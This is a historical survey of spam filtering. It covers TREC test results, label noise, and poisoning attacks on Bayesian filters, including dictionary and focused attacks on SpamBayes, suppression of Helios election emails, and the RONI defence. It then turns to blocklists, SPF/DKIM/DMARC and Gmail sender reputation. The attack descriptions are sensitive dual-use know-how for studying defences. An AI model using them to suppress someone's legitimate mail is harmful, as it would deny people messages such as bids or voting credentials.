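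| Source of filter | Public: immediate | Public: delayed | Mr. X: immediate | Mr. X: delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelis Assis | 0.054% | 0.167% | 0.036% | 0.065% |
| Tufts University | 0.060% | 0.204% | 0.069% | 0.145% |
| Jozef Stefan Institute | 0.061% | 0.246% | 0.081% | 0.063% |
| CRM114 | 0.114% | 0.276% | 0.139% | 0.113% |
| Humboldt University and Strato | 0.131% | 0.142% | 0.118% | 0.136% |

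On the public mail, delaying the labels roughly tripled the ranking error of Assis's filter, which had been the best with immediate labels. The filter from Humboldt University and the internet company Strato had almost the same error as before and became the best. Anyone relying on a test with immediate feedback would therefore have picked the wrong filter for a user who reads mail every few days. Two of the filters did slightly better on Mr. X's mail with delayed labels, but this was rare.

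Cormack also compared the new mail with the old and concluded that "spammers have not defeated filters". For Mr. X, the lowest ranking error fell from 0.045% on the 2003 and 2004 mail to 0.036% on the new mail, although his spam had increased by about half. However, the filters had changed as well as the spam, and a detailed comparison had not yet been done. The filters also received the correct label for every message immediately, which few users would provide.

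### Learning from fewer labels

Cormack (2007), in *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview*, described four kinds of feedback. Filters received a label after every message, labels only for an early part of the mail, labels only for certain users' messages, or a fixed number of labels on request.

D. Sculley and Gabriel Wachman of Tufts University entered a fast version of a support vector machine (SVM). Like the maximum entropy filter, it sets all its weights together, but it sets them to separate spam from ham by the widest possible margin. Its features were all the four-character sequences in the first 3,000 characters of a message, so "viagra" produced "viag", "iagr" and "agra". Disguising one part of a long word therefore left some of its features intact.

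An ordinary SVM takes longer to train as mail accumulates. In *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, Sculley and Wachman saved time by retraining only on the latest 500, 1,000 or 5,000 messages, and only when the filter had misclassified a message or classified it correctly by too small a margin. The version that retrained on the latest 1,000 messages processed the whole public collection in 214 seconds, not counting feature extraction. The table compares its ranking error with that of SpamProbe, a free filter.

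| Labels available | Number of labels | Tufts filter | SpamProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 75,419 | 0.010% | 0.062% |
| First 10,000 messages | 10,000 | 0.023% | 0.137% |
| Some users' messages | 30,388 | 0.086% | 0.487% |
| Requested by the filter | 1,000 | 0.014% | not tested |
| First 1,000 messages | 1,000 | 0.111% | not tested |
| Random messages | 1,000 | 2.954% | not tested |

The filter did nearly as well when it chose which 1,000 messages to have labeled as when every message was labeled. It requested a label whenever a message fell close to the boundary between spam and ham. Two other versions had ranking errors above 0.04% because they requested too few labels, leaving some of their allowance unused. Choosing messages at random worked far worse, probably because only about one message in 75 was labeled, which left the filter almost untrained for much of the early mail.

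Labels from other users were also less useful. After training on some users' mail, the filter had a ranking error of 0.019% on later messages to those users and 1.75% on everyone else's. Training on everyone's mail gave almost the same error for the original group, 0.018%. Sculley and Wachman suggested that one shared filter might serve users as well as individual ones, which Graham had not expected. However, the comparison measured accuracy only on recorded mail, and a spammer has more to gain from studying a filter that protects many people.

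In *Three Non-Bayesian Methods of Spam Filtration* (2007), Kato, Langeway and colleagues reported that an SVM built into CRM114 was two to three times as accurate as the program's established method.

### When users give the wrong label

By 2007 a single wrong label could noticeably affect the scores. Message 23,337 in the public collection was a German stock tip written entirely in capitals. The three Tufts filters confidently classified it as spam, but its official label was ham, so their measured ranking errors jumped. With 25,220 ham messages in the collection, one that scores above every spam adds 1/25,220, or about 0.004 percentage points, to the ranking error. That is more than a third of a Tufts filter's final error of 0.010%. Sculley and Wachman doubted that people would agree closely enough about labels for anyone to measure further improvement on this task.

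Wrong labels also affect what a filter learns. Suppose "pills" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams and 2 of 1,000 ham messages, making it 100 times as common in spam. If users mislabel a random 2% of their mail, about 4 of those 200 spams end up among the ham, and the word then appears only about 33 times as common in spam. Naive Bayes would still treat it as strong evidence of spam, but an SVM that retrains on its apparent mistakes may change many weights to fit one wrong label.

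A May 2007 draft plan for the track, Cormack (2007), *TREC 2007 Spam Track*, included "noisy" feedback, in which some labels are wrong, but the track used four other kinds. The following year, Sculley and Cormack (2008), *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, tested the effect of wrong labels on the spam filters of the time. They knew of no earlier study of this. They found that filters that were nearly perfect with accurate labels could perform worse, or even fail, when some labels were wrong.

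Unlike the mistakes in the "pills" example, real ones are unlikely to be spread evenly. Graham-Cumming had heard that people reported legitimate mailing lists as spam because it was easier than unsubscribing. If enough people do this to one airline's offers, a shared filter may start blocking them for customers who want them. People who retrieve phishing messages from the spam folder can train the filter to deliver more of them. Spammers can also submit false labels deliberately.

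*Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007) used the term "gray mail" for messages that one user could reasonably call spam and another could want. The researchers compared four ways to detect it. The most reliable method learned from mass mailings that different users had labeled differently. In preliminary experiments, even an imperfect detector consistently improved an ordinary filter.

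### Live mail and spammers who react

A recorded collection of mail goes out of date, and developers can tune their filters to it once it is public. To test filters on current mail, the Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS) planned a live challenge for August 2007. Filters would process spam and ham for 24 hours as it arrived, according to Virus Bulletin's *MIT Spam Conference 2007* (2007). They would also receive simulated user feedback and the sender and recipient details that mail servers exchange before a message. Developers could not tune their filters to this mail in advance, but spammers would have had little chance to find out which messages the filters blocked, let alone change their campaigns within a day.

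The same limitation applies more strongly to recorded mail. Spammers had adapted it to the filters of their own time, so it contains disguised words and padding, but it does not change in response to what the filter under test blocks. Test results can therefore be misleading. A test on recorded mail would have favoured Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter over naive Bayes, even though a spammer who could send test messages could defeat the maximum entropy filter more easily.

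The Tufts filter had a weakness that the TREC tests were also unlikely to expose. It ignored everything after the first 3,000 characters, so a spammer who discovered this could have hidden the sales pitch by putting enough innocent text before it, though the headers would still have counted. Researchers can add such attacks to recorded mail, as Jorgensen and colleagues did when they padded spam from the 2006 TREC collection, but the test then depends on how well the researchers imagine what a spammer would do.

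More recent studies do not always keep their mail in date order. In 2025 Kulal and colleagues tested their spelling-correcting filter on phishing messages newer than those it had learned from, but all their legitimate mail came from Enron and was older than both sets of phishing messages. Their test therefore gives some indication of how the filter handles newer phishing, but not of how often it would block today's legitimate mail.

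## Poisoning the training mail, 2004 to 2010

The main TREC tests gave filters the correct label for every message, but spammers can poison a filter even when every label is correct. When users correctly report spam full of ordinary words, the filter can learn to block legitimate mail that contains those words.

The danger of poisoned training mail was not obvious at first. In December 2003, participants in the SpamBayes mailing list discussed whether spam padded with random words was a sign of future problems. Tim Peters, who had just received a message containing "paleozoic", "couscous" and "stegosaurus", replied that he could see trouble only if a user carelessly trained the filter on such messages as ham (quoted in Coe, 2003, *Is this a sign of future problems ?*).

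### Common words in every spam

Three months later, *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Stern, Mason and Shepherd, 2004) described an attack that works when users label everything correctly. Stern and Shepherd were at Dalhousie University, and Mason had created SpamAssassin. They used the same linguistics mailing-list collection as Dalvi and colleagues. To each spam they added two words in the subject and 100 in the body, drawn at random from the 1,000 most common English words. Each of these words therefore appeared in about a tenth of the spam.

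They then trained a naive Bayes filter on part of this mail and tested it on the rest. When the filter used every word, its precision (the share of blocked messages that were spam) fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. When it used only the most informative words, precision fell from 94.5% to 84.5%. These figures imply that the first version blocked about 235 legitimate messages instead of 87, and the second about 88 instead of 28.

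The attack did not help spam get through. The filters caught 99.6% of the original spam and all of the padded spam. A spammer could benefit only indirectly, if users lost so much legitimate mail that they stopped using their filters.

Stern and colleagues therefore doubted that spammers would cooperate. All the most active senders would have to pad their messages with common words. But a spammer who left those words out would get more mail delivered than competitors who included them, and would also weaken the attack. The researchers compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

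They also expected the attack to work slowly on filters that had already learned from plenty of clean mail. New filters that had received none would be more vulnerable.

One countermeasure was to ignore the most common words, but this could leave a filter with only the headers to score in a short message. Stern and colleagues preferred to give each word a level of trust, based on how hard it would be for a stranger to guess that the recipient used it. The filter would move the scores of easily guessed words toward a neutral 0.5 and leave names and specialist terms alone. This approach relies on the same personal words that Graham had counted on to defeat padding. The researchers did not test either countermeasure. A SpamAssassin (2004) talk that September presented their attack as one "that does work" if the spammer could force users to train their filters on the messages.

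### Spam containing a single word

Poisoning can also make a filter miss spam. Graham-Cumming tried this in 2006 by sending a filter huge numbers of spams that each contained one made-up word, such as "HLAHEJGE".

The attack lowers the share of spam that contains a given real word, because one-word spams increase the total number of spams without adding to that word's count. If "pills" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams and 2 of 1,000 ham messages, its SpamBayes score is about 0.99. After 100,000 one-word spams, it occurs in 200 of 101,000 spams, or about 0.2%. This is the same as its rate in ham, so "pills" has become neutral.

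Graham-Cumming tested the idea on a naive Bayes filter that learned from every message, using its own classification as the label. He gave each one-word message the headers of a real spam so that the filter would always classify it as spam. He then mixed these messages with 6,658 ham messages and 3,417 spams from his own mail.

Without an attack, the filter caught 99.80% of spam and blocked 0.06% of ham. With 100 one-word messages for every real spam, it caught just under 97%. The attacker had to send 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of the 3,417 spams delivered, or nearly 3,400 for each one. The attack also helped the user slightly, because the filter stopped blocking one legitimate message. The effect may have been small partly because the attack messages contained real spam headers, so they diluted the evidence from the body but not from the headers.

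Graham-Cumming suggested two simple defences, which were to stop the filter from training on its own verdicts and to delete rare words from its database. Deleting words would fully work only for filters that divide by the total number of words. A filter that divides by the number of messages would also have to subtract the messages those words came from. He noted that filters that count words were easier to attack in another way, since a spammer could put many made-up words in each message and so send fewer messages.

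After reviewing this experiment and the earlier ones, he concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". He used the term for padding as well as for attacks on training data.

### Why every extra word helps

In 2008 Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker could do much more damage with far fewer messages. In their scenario, an organization trains one copy of SpamBayes on all its employees' mail and retrains it regularly, perhaps every week. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the headers, and the organization always labels the attack messages as spam when it trains the filter.

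The researchers thought an attacker could easily get such messages into the training data. An organization that trains on all its mail will include them automatically. People who choose and label the training messages by hand will correctly mark the attack messages as spam. Some users train a filter only on its mistakes, so the attacker has to write messages that the current filter misclassifies.

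Nelson and colleagues considered two motives. A spammer might want to make the filter so unreliable that the victim turns it off and sees every advertisement. A company competing for a contract might want to keep its rivals' bids from reaching the customer.

In both cases, the attacker wants the victim's next legitimate message to get a high spam score. Call the attack message a and the next legitimate message m. The attacker does not know m exactly but has some idea, p, of how likely each word is to appear in it. The best attack message is the one that achieves

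max over a of E[I_a(m)], with m drawn from p

where I_a(m) is the score SpamBayes gives m after learning from a, and E is the average over the messages the attacker thinks might arrive.

In SpamBayes, adding a word to the attack message changes only that word's score, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An extra word therefore either helps the attacker or makes no difference. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best to include every possible word, which is called a dictionary attack. A focused attack needs only the words in one expected message, but the attacker must know what that message will contain.

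The argument depends on longer messages having no drawback for the attacker. Longer messages are especially effective against SpamBayes, because a word in a 90,000-word spam adds as much to the spam count as a word in a ten-word spam.

### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues made two kinds of attack message. One contained all 98,568 words in the dictionary of Aspell, a free spelling checker. The other contained the 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet posts, including slang and common misspellings. About 61,000 words appeared in both.

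They added copies of these messages to training sets of 10,000 messages from the 2005 TREC collection, half of them spam. With about 100 attack messages, or 1% of the training data, the Usenet version caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of ham. The Aspell version did less damage, probably because people don't write email entirely in dictionary words.

The attack was much larger than 1% when measured in tokens instead of messages. When attack messages made up 2% of the training data, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, and the Aspell version 7 times as many. An ordinary message therefore had just under 300 tokens, and each Usenet attack message was more than 300 times as long.

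Even so, SpamBayes did much worse than the error rate of about 1% that Kearns and Li's limit makes unavoidable at this level of control. It misclassified 36% of ham, which is an overall error rate of 18% when half the mail is ham, although this attacker could not choose the labels.

### Which words the attack changes most

The formula for a token's score explains why 100 messages can outweigh 10,000. Suppose the training mail contains 5,000 spams and 5,000 ham messages, and one word, perhaps a technical term, occurs in 5 ham messages and no spam. Its raw score, before smoothing, is 0. After 100 dictionary messages it occurs in 100 of 5,100 spams, so the score becomes

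(100 / 5,100) / [(100 / 5,100) + (5 / 5,000)] ≈ 0.95

The word has gone from a sign of ham to a strong sign of spam. Five attack messages would have been enough to make it neutral.

A common word's score changes much less. If the word occurs in 500 ham messages and 50 spams, its score starts at 0.09. The attack raises the number of spams that contain it to 150 of 5,100, which raises the score only to 0.23, so the word still counts as evidence of ham.

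Training on more clean mail gives some protection. With ten times as much training mail and the same word rates, the technical term would occur in 50 ham messages, and 100 attack messages would raise its score to 0.67. Stern and colleagues had made the same point about established filters. Their own attack could change the scores of common words because it padded all the spam, while Nelson and colleagues added a small number of messages to a large amount of ordinary mail.

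An undated blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) suggested using this difference to poison a particular word. Poisoning would not work well on a word that already appeared often in someone's legitimate mail, but it might work on one that was about to become common. The post's examples were "Fahrenheit" just before the release of Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, and "Whitewater" early in the Clinton administration.

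### Blocking one expected message

A focused attack needs fewer words because the attacker can guess what the targeted message will contain. In Nelson and colleagues' example, a dishonest contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of rival companies, their products and their employees. If bids follow a standard template, the attacker can include words from the template too.

To test this, the researchers chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and trained SpamBayes on 5,000 others. They sent 300 attack messages for each target and varied the chance that the attacker would guess each token in the target. When the attacker guessed 30% of the tokens, SpamBayes changed its classification of 60% of the targets from ham to spam or unsure. The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.

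A message can end up in the spam folder even if the attacker fails to guess most of its words. The attack sharply raises the spam scores of the guessed words. It also lowers the scores of the other words, because it adds spams that do not contain them, but not by enough to offset the increase.

The researchers' published results differ on how many messages the attack requires. In the 2008 paper, an attacker who guessed half the tokens and sent 100 messages changed the classification of the target only 32% of the time. Barreno's 2008 thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, covers the same attacks but puts the figure at nearly 100% for an inbox of the same size. It also repeats the mistaken 16%. A later test, reported by Barreno and colleagues in 2010, came closer to the thesis. When the attacker guessed half the tokens and sent about ten messages, 1% of an inbox of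 about 1,000, SpamBayes still delivered only 5.8% of the targets as ham.

### Testing each message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues' first defence was to measure the damage that each message would do before the filter learned from it. They called this Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It works as follows:

1. Choose 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from mail with known labels.
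2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Compare how many of the 50 test messages each filter classifies correctly.
4. Repeat with other random choices, five times in all, and average the results.
5. Leave the new message out of the training data if it causes a large enough drop in accuracy.

In the first experiment, every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average. None of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between these figures would catch all the dictionary messages without rejecting any ordinary spam. The very small training sets made the damage easier to detect, since one new message was almost 5% of the data.

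The defence could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary mail. These messages target a single email that has not yet arrived, and the test messages may have little in common with it.

In the larger 2010 test, Barreno and colleagues used training sets of 100 messages. They rejected a new message if it reduced accuracy much more than ordinary messages did, with the cutoff set three standard deviations below the median change. The table shows how SpamBayes classified ham when dictionary messages made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages. The idealized "every word" attack contains all possible words.

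| Attack and defence | Ham labelled ham | Ham labelled unsure | Ham labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Aspell words, no defence | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words, no defence | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every word, no defence | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |
| Any of these attacks, with RONI | 95% | 4.6% | 0.3% |

RONI again rejected every dictionary message. It also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail, which explains why slightly less ham got through than with no attack and no defence. When there was no attack, RONI improved spam filtering, raising the share of spam labelled as spam from 80% to 87%. Training on some ordinary messages apparently makes SpamBayes less accurate.

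The defence now stopped some focused attacks, but not many. The next table shows how often SpamBayes still labelled the target message ham.

| Share of the target's tokens guessed | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

An attacker who guessed every token was easier to detect, because the attack messages shared more words with other mail. RONI still removed only 25% of the attack messages, and the filter failed to classify about four out of five target messages as ham.

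The method is also slow because it trains and tests several filters for every message. Training took about 100 times as long in the researchers' unoptimized version. Barreno and colleagues warned that the method might also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, because these can look more like ham than like earlier spam. Their experiments would not have shown how serious this problem was, because they drew training and test messages at random from the same collection instead of in date order, so the filter rarely had to deal with anything new.

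### Moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues' second defence kept the poisoned messages in the training mail and adjusted the thresholds between ham, unsure and spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham. If it raised every score equally, the messages would stay in the same order, and higher thresholds would still separate ham from spam.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers trained SpamBayes on half of the training mail and scored the other half. For each possible threshold t, they calculated

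g(t) = (spam below t) / (spam below t + ham above t)

For a threshold t, g is the share of messages on the wrong side of t that are spam. The lower threshold was set where g was 0.05 and the upper one where g was 0.95. Values of 0.10 and 0.90 were also tried.

With these thresholds, SpamBayes never labelled ham as spam during a dictionary attack, and labelled only a moderate amount of it unsure. But it also labelled almost all spam unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training mail, so users would have had to sort through the spam themselves. This was probably because some ham now scored almost as high as spam, so the upper threshold had to be above nearly every message's score to keep ham out of the spam folder.

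### Suppressing election mail

Nearly a decade after the SpamBayes attack, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, in *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, tried a focused attack on messages from Helios, an online voting system. Users of Helios include the International Association for Cryptologic Research, which has elected its board with it. Helios emails each voter a link, an ID and a password, without which they cannot vote. An attacker who kept these messages from certain groups of voters might change the result of an election.

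Helios messages are easy to predict because they follow a template. The researchers wrote 50 attack messages that alternated words from the template with words typical of spam. Each had 115 words, the average length of a real Helios message. Together they contained 5,750 words, about a sixteenth as many as a single Usenet dictionary message.

The researchers trained Bogofilter on 11,000 messages from a collection of Enron mail with added spam, and then on the attack messages one at a time. After each one, they tested the filter on 12 genuine Helios messages from four made-up elections. The spam scores rose sharply after only a few attack messages, and some passed the 99% at which Bogofilter labels a message spam. When they trained the filter on the whole collection, they still found cases in which fewer than 50 attack messages were enough.

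The test assumed that the victim would mark every attack message as spam. But Bogofilter can also learn automatically from messages that it classifies as spam, in which case the victim might never see them. Jonker and colleagues acknowledged that a real attack would also depend on voters overlooking the missing invitation and election officials neglecting to tell people to check their spam folders. Simple precautions include adding the election address to a list of approved senders and notifying voters by text message.

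The researchers did not try the attack on Gmail, because they feared that its shared filter might learn from their messages and start blocking invitations to real elections, which they would have had no way to undo. They pointed out that an attacker could open an account with a large mail service, send the attack messages to that account and report them as spam, without writing to any voter.

### How filter developers reacted

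Mason sent Nelson and colleagues' paper to the SpamBayes mailing list in April 2008. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) said he thought the attack was very similar to the one he had described with Stern and Shepherd, and that he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. He wondered how large the attack messages had to be, and suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learned from each message. He thought RONI might be worth adding anyway.

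Limiting how many tokens a filter learns from each message would force a dictionary attacker to send many more messages. With a limit of 300 tokens, the attacker would need 300 messages to cover the Usenet list once, and 30,000 to put every word in 100 spams. But a limit would not stop a focused attack, since those messages can be as short as ordinary mail. Limits can also create new weaknesses. In the discussion of SpamAssassin's *Bug 3173*, one participant objected to limiting how many tokens the program processed. He thought it would aid the "Bayes poisoning that we have been seeing", presumably because a spammer could use up the limit with innocent text.

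Van Gasse (2008), a SpamBayes user, replied to Mason in *interesting paper* that he already did something like RONI intuitively when he trained the filter by hand. This defence could work against dictionary messages, which are conspicuously long. Barreno was more doubtful, and argued in a thesis that only the most sophisticated users would have any idea whether a particular spam might damage their filter.

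Other filters that used SpamBayes' algorithm were probably vulnerable too, including the one in Mozilla's Thunderbird mail program, according to *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a book chapter on the SpamBayes experiments. The effect would depend on how much weight each program gave to the learned score, and Barreno thought it might be small for SpamAssassin, which also runs many other tests.

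### Did anyone use these attacks?

There is little evidence that spammers deliberately poisoned filters in this way. Mason's experience suggests that it was uncommon before 2008, if it happened at all. The *Bug 3173* discussion mentions real "Bayes poisoning", which had not yet worked, but many people used that term for padding. Huang and colleagues' 2011 report that spammers' known attacks were mostly evasion also suggests that poisoning was uncommon.

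Spammers sometimes poisoned filters by accident. Random-word padding had turned the average dictionary word into a sign of spam in Lowd and Meek's filters, as Stern and colleagues had predicted. The spammers were probably just trying to get their messages delivered. Lowd and Meek did not measure whether this change caused the filters to block more legitimate mail.

The lack of reports is better evidence against dictionary attacks than against focused ones. A spammer who wanted to make filters useless would have to send huge messages to many people, and developers who collected spam would probably have noticed. A focused attack might involve only ten short messages to one company. The recipients would mark them as spam and forget them, and if an expected bid later failed to arrive, they would have little reason to suspect the filter's training data.

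## From what a message says to who sent it, 2003 to 2026

Disguises, padding and poisoned training mail all depend on words, which cost a spammer almost nothing to change. Sending addresses are more expensive, because a spammer has to buy, rent or steal a machine, a domain or an account to send from, and replace it once receivers stop accepting its mail. Hearn (2014), in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*, said this was why lists of abusive addresses worked better than rules about wording. Mike Hearn had spent about four and a half years on the team that fought abuse of Gmail, Google's webmail service, which kept word patterns only as a last resort. Because of one such pattern, Gmail once discarded the mail of an Italian woman called Olivia Gradina, whose name contains "viagra" if the space is ignored.

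### Blocklists of sending machines

Many early mail servers were open relays, which passed on mail from anyone to anyone. Lopp's *The Death of Decentralized Email* describes how spammers sent these servers a single message addressed to thousands of people and left the owners to pay for delivering it. Administrators closed their own relays, refused mail from any that stayed open, and shared lists of them.

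A receiving server checks such a blocklist through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates domain names into internet addresses. If a machine at 203.0.113.7 connects, the server looks up a name such as 7.113.0.203.list.example. If the name exists, the machine is on the list, and the server can refuse the connection.

List operators and bulk mailers often disagreed about what counted as spam. MAPS, one of the earliest blocklists, published a page titled "How to Sue Us", and at least three companies sued it in 2000. Some operators listed whole ranges of addresses, which blocked innocent senders whose addresses were near a spammer's. The lists also missed a lot of spam. *RepuScore* (Singaraju and Kang, 2007) cited a study in which two or more lists together identified only 50% of spam.

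Spammers got around the lists with botnets, networks of infected computers that supplied many addresses with no record of spam. In response, spam fighters mapped the address ranges that internet providers assign to homes, since home computers should not send mail directly. Receivers could then refuse mail from those ranges without waiting for complaints. Botnets sent enormous amounts of spam, but Hearn considered it the easiest kind to filter and spent very little time on it.

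### One forged message and three checks

A blocklist does not show whether a machine is allowed to send mail for the domain in the From address, which is the address a reader sees. Three standards deal with this problem. Suppose a spammer's server at 203.0.113.7 sends a message with the From address alerts@bank.example.

Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the bank publishes a list in DNS of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the envelope sender, an address that the sending server announces before it transmits the message, rather than the domain in the From line. If the spammer announces an address at bank.example, the check fails. But the spammer can register offers.example, list 203.0.113.7 as one of its servers, and announce an address there. SPF then passes, although the reader still sees the bank's name. SPF can also fail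 for genuine mail. If a customer's old university address forwards a message from the bank, the message arrives from the university's server, which is not on the bank's list.

With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs the body and selected headers with a private key, and the receiver verifies the signature with a public key that the signing domain publishes in DNS. The spammer cannot sign for bank.example without the bank's key, but can produce a valid signature for offers.example. A valid signature proves that the signing domain handled the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts, but the signing domain need not be the one in the From line. A mailing list that adds a footer to a genuine message can break its signature.

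DMARC, short for Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance, connects both checks to the From line. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, set out the current rules:

1. The receiver takes the domain from the From line, here bank.example.
2. It finds which domains passed SPF or DKIM, here offers.example.
3. It checks whether at least one of them matches the From domain. In "strict" mode the two must be identical, while in "relaxed" mode they need only belong to the same organization, as mail.bank.example and bank.example do.
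4. If none matches, DMARC fails, and the receiver looks up the bank's published preference, which may be to take no action, to treat the message as suspicious, or to reject it.

The forged message fails at the third step. The receiver does not have to follow the bank's preference, since genuine messages sometimes fail too.

A DMARC pass shows only that the domain's owner authorized the use of its name. A spammer can register bank-alerts.example, or use "Example Bank" as the display name for an offers.example address, and still pass all three checks. Herr and Levine state that DMARC does not address either trick or analyse content.

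Gmail applied the same idea before DMARC existed. Google (2008) announced an arrangement with eBay and PayPal to reject any message that claimed to come from their main domains but failed verification. DMARC lets any domain owner ask for such treatment without a private agreement. It remained an informational document until May 2026, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, moved it to the standards track. According to *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026), the new version lets domain owners set a policy for nonexistent subdomains, and finds the organization behind a domain by searching DNS level by level instead of consulting a separate list.

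### When spammers authenticate their own domains

SPF's promoters knew that spammers could use it too. Meng Weng Wong, executive director of the SPF Council, included a section for spammers in *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*. In its headings, he told them to publish SPF records, sign with DomainKeys (DKIM's forerunner), buy their own domains or reuse expired ones, and try to fool reputation services.

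Many spammers authenticated their mail. *Mapping the email universe*, a study published by Virus Bulletin, found that six times more spam than ham passed SPF, and concluded that the check was not very useful for identifying legitimate senders. That figure partly reflects the larger volume of spam, so it does not mean that a given spam message was more likely to pass than a ham message.

eWeek argued that spammers who authenticated were playing into their opponents' hands, because authentication gives a receiver a reliable name under which to keep a record. Without it, a forger could benefit from a bank's good record, and forged spam would damage that record. With DMARC, a receiver can count only the messages that pass toward the bank's reputation.

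A domain is also a better basis for a record than an internet address. Singaraju and Kang noted that several organizations may share one address, so a spammer at one harms the others. An organization can keep its domain when it moves to another provider, but they noted that it loses the history tied to its old address.

### How Gmail scored senders

Bradley Taylor's *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006) described how Gmail used such records. Taylor designed the filter that replaced SpamAssassin, which Gmail had used at launch.

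Gmail first identified the sending domain through SPF or DomainKeys. Because few domains used either, it also made a "best guess" by checking whether the sending machine probably belonged to the domain. *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a reader's summary of the paper, reported that these methods identified the sender of 74% of ham and about 40% of spam.

Each domain had a score from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of its mail that was not spam. A message counted as spam if its domain scored below about 5 and as ham if it scored above about 80. Only mail from domains in between went to a statistical filter that examined the content. Adding good words to the body therefore made no difference for mail from domains at either end of the scale.

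Most domains scored near one end of the scale or the other. In *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, Buchheit (2007), who had created Gmail, quoted Taylor's finding that spammy domains clustered around zero and others clustered more loosely between 90 and 100. Much of the mail in between came from legitimate bulk senders with poor practices. Careful bulk senders could score very well, as eBay did with 98.2.

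The score combined users' votes with the filter's own past verdicts. Votes counted for much more, which let users correct the filter. Hearn added that most votes in a sender's favor were implicit, because a user who left a message unmarked was treating it as legitimate. The system therefore had to track wanted mail as well as spam, or a sender's score could never recover. It defined spam as whatever users called spam, which also ended many of the arguments that had surrounded blocklists.

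However, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen pointed out in *The War Against Spam* that many users rarely or never voted, especially those who downloaded their mail to another program. If fewer than half the recipients of a new spam reported it, a system that treated every unmarked copy as ham would learn mostly wrong labels for that message. Google used rules of thumb to choose more reliable examples.

### A domain's score over nine days

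Taylor's formula was simple, according to the abstract of his paper. Singaraju and Kang used a moving average for RepuScore, their proposed system for sharing reputations between organizations, and it shows how such scores behave. If g is the percentage of a domain's mail today that was not spam, then

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × g

A larger α gives more weight to the past. Suppose α is 0.7, a new domain starts at 50, and 98% of its mail is normally wanted. On days 4 and 5, a spammer controls its server and the wanted share falls to 10%.

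| Day | Mail that was not spam | Score at end of day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 64.4 |
| 2 | 98% | 74.5 |
| 3 | 98% | 81.5 |
| 4 | 10% | 60.1 |
| 5 | 10% | 45.1 |
| 6 | 98% | 60.9 |
| 7 | 98% | 72.1 |
| 8 | 98% | 79.8 |
| 9 | 98% | 85.3 |

With a threshold of 80 and one update a day, all the spam sent on day 4 would reach inboxes without a content check, because the filter would still be using the score from day 3. The domain would then need four clean days to get back above 80. With α at 0.3, the first day of spam would cut the score to 31.5, but one clean day would raise it to 78. A spammer could exploit this quick recovery by alternating wanted mail and spam.

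The starting score also involves a compromise. Under this formula, a domain that starts at 90 and sends only spam gets its first day's mail into inboxes and takes nine days to fall below 5, but mail from a domain that starts at 0 goes straight to the spam folder, where few people will see it and vote for it. Hearn wrote that Gmail had to let mail from unknown senders through to find out whether users wanted it. Spammers therefore tried to finish sending before the score fell. Gmail's first system took hours to recalculate scores, and its engineers eventually replaced it with one that updated them continuously.

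### Scoring links as well as senders

Gmail later scored other features of a message, especially the domains in its links, because a spammer could reword the pitch but still had to link to the shop. Spammers who broke up the link and asked readers to reassemble it lost sales, because many readers could not or would not. Spammers next registered random domains in bulk under the cheapest top-level domains, and the reputations of those top-level domains collapsed. They then moved to free blogs and link-shortening services, where their links shared a reputable domain with other people's. The owners of those services had to find and remove the spammers' pages.

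Scores also spread from one feature to another. If a link with a bad score appeared in mail from an unknown internet address, the address got a bad score too, and an unknown link in mail from a bad address got one as well. Hearn thought this important because a spammer had to replace everything at once. If a spammer switched to new machines but reused one old link, the new machines' addresses would also get bad scores.

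### Borrowed reputations

Spammers who could not build a good reputation could send mail through a large webmail service that already had one. That mail was authenticated and came from a domain that receivers could hardly block. Taylor and colleagues reported that spammers were opening thousands of accounts automatically and getting people, some paid and some unwitting, to solve the picture puzzles meant to prevent this. Gmail was especially attractive to spammers because it left the user's internet address out of the headers.

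Providers responded by making accounts harder to get. According to Hearn, a thousand Gmail accounts cost spammers about $25 at first and about $100 by 2014, while a thousand Hotmail or Outlook.com accounts cost $10. He thought the price could not rise much further, because spammers would then find it profitable to buy phone cards to pass the services' phone checks.

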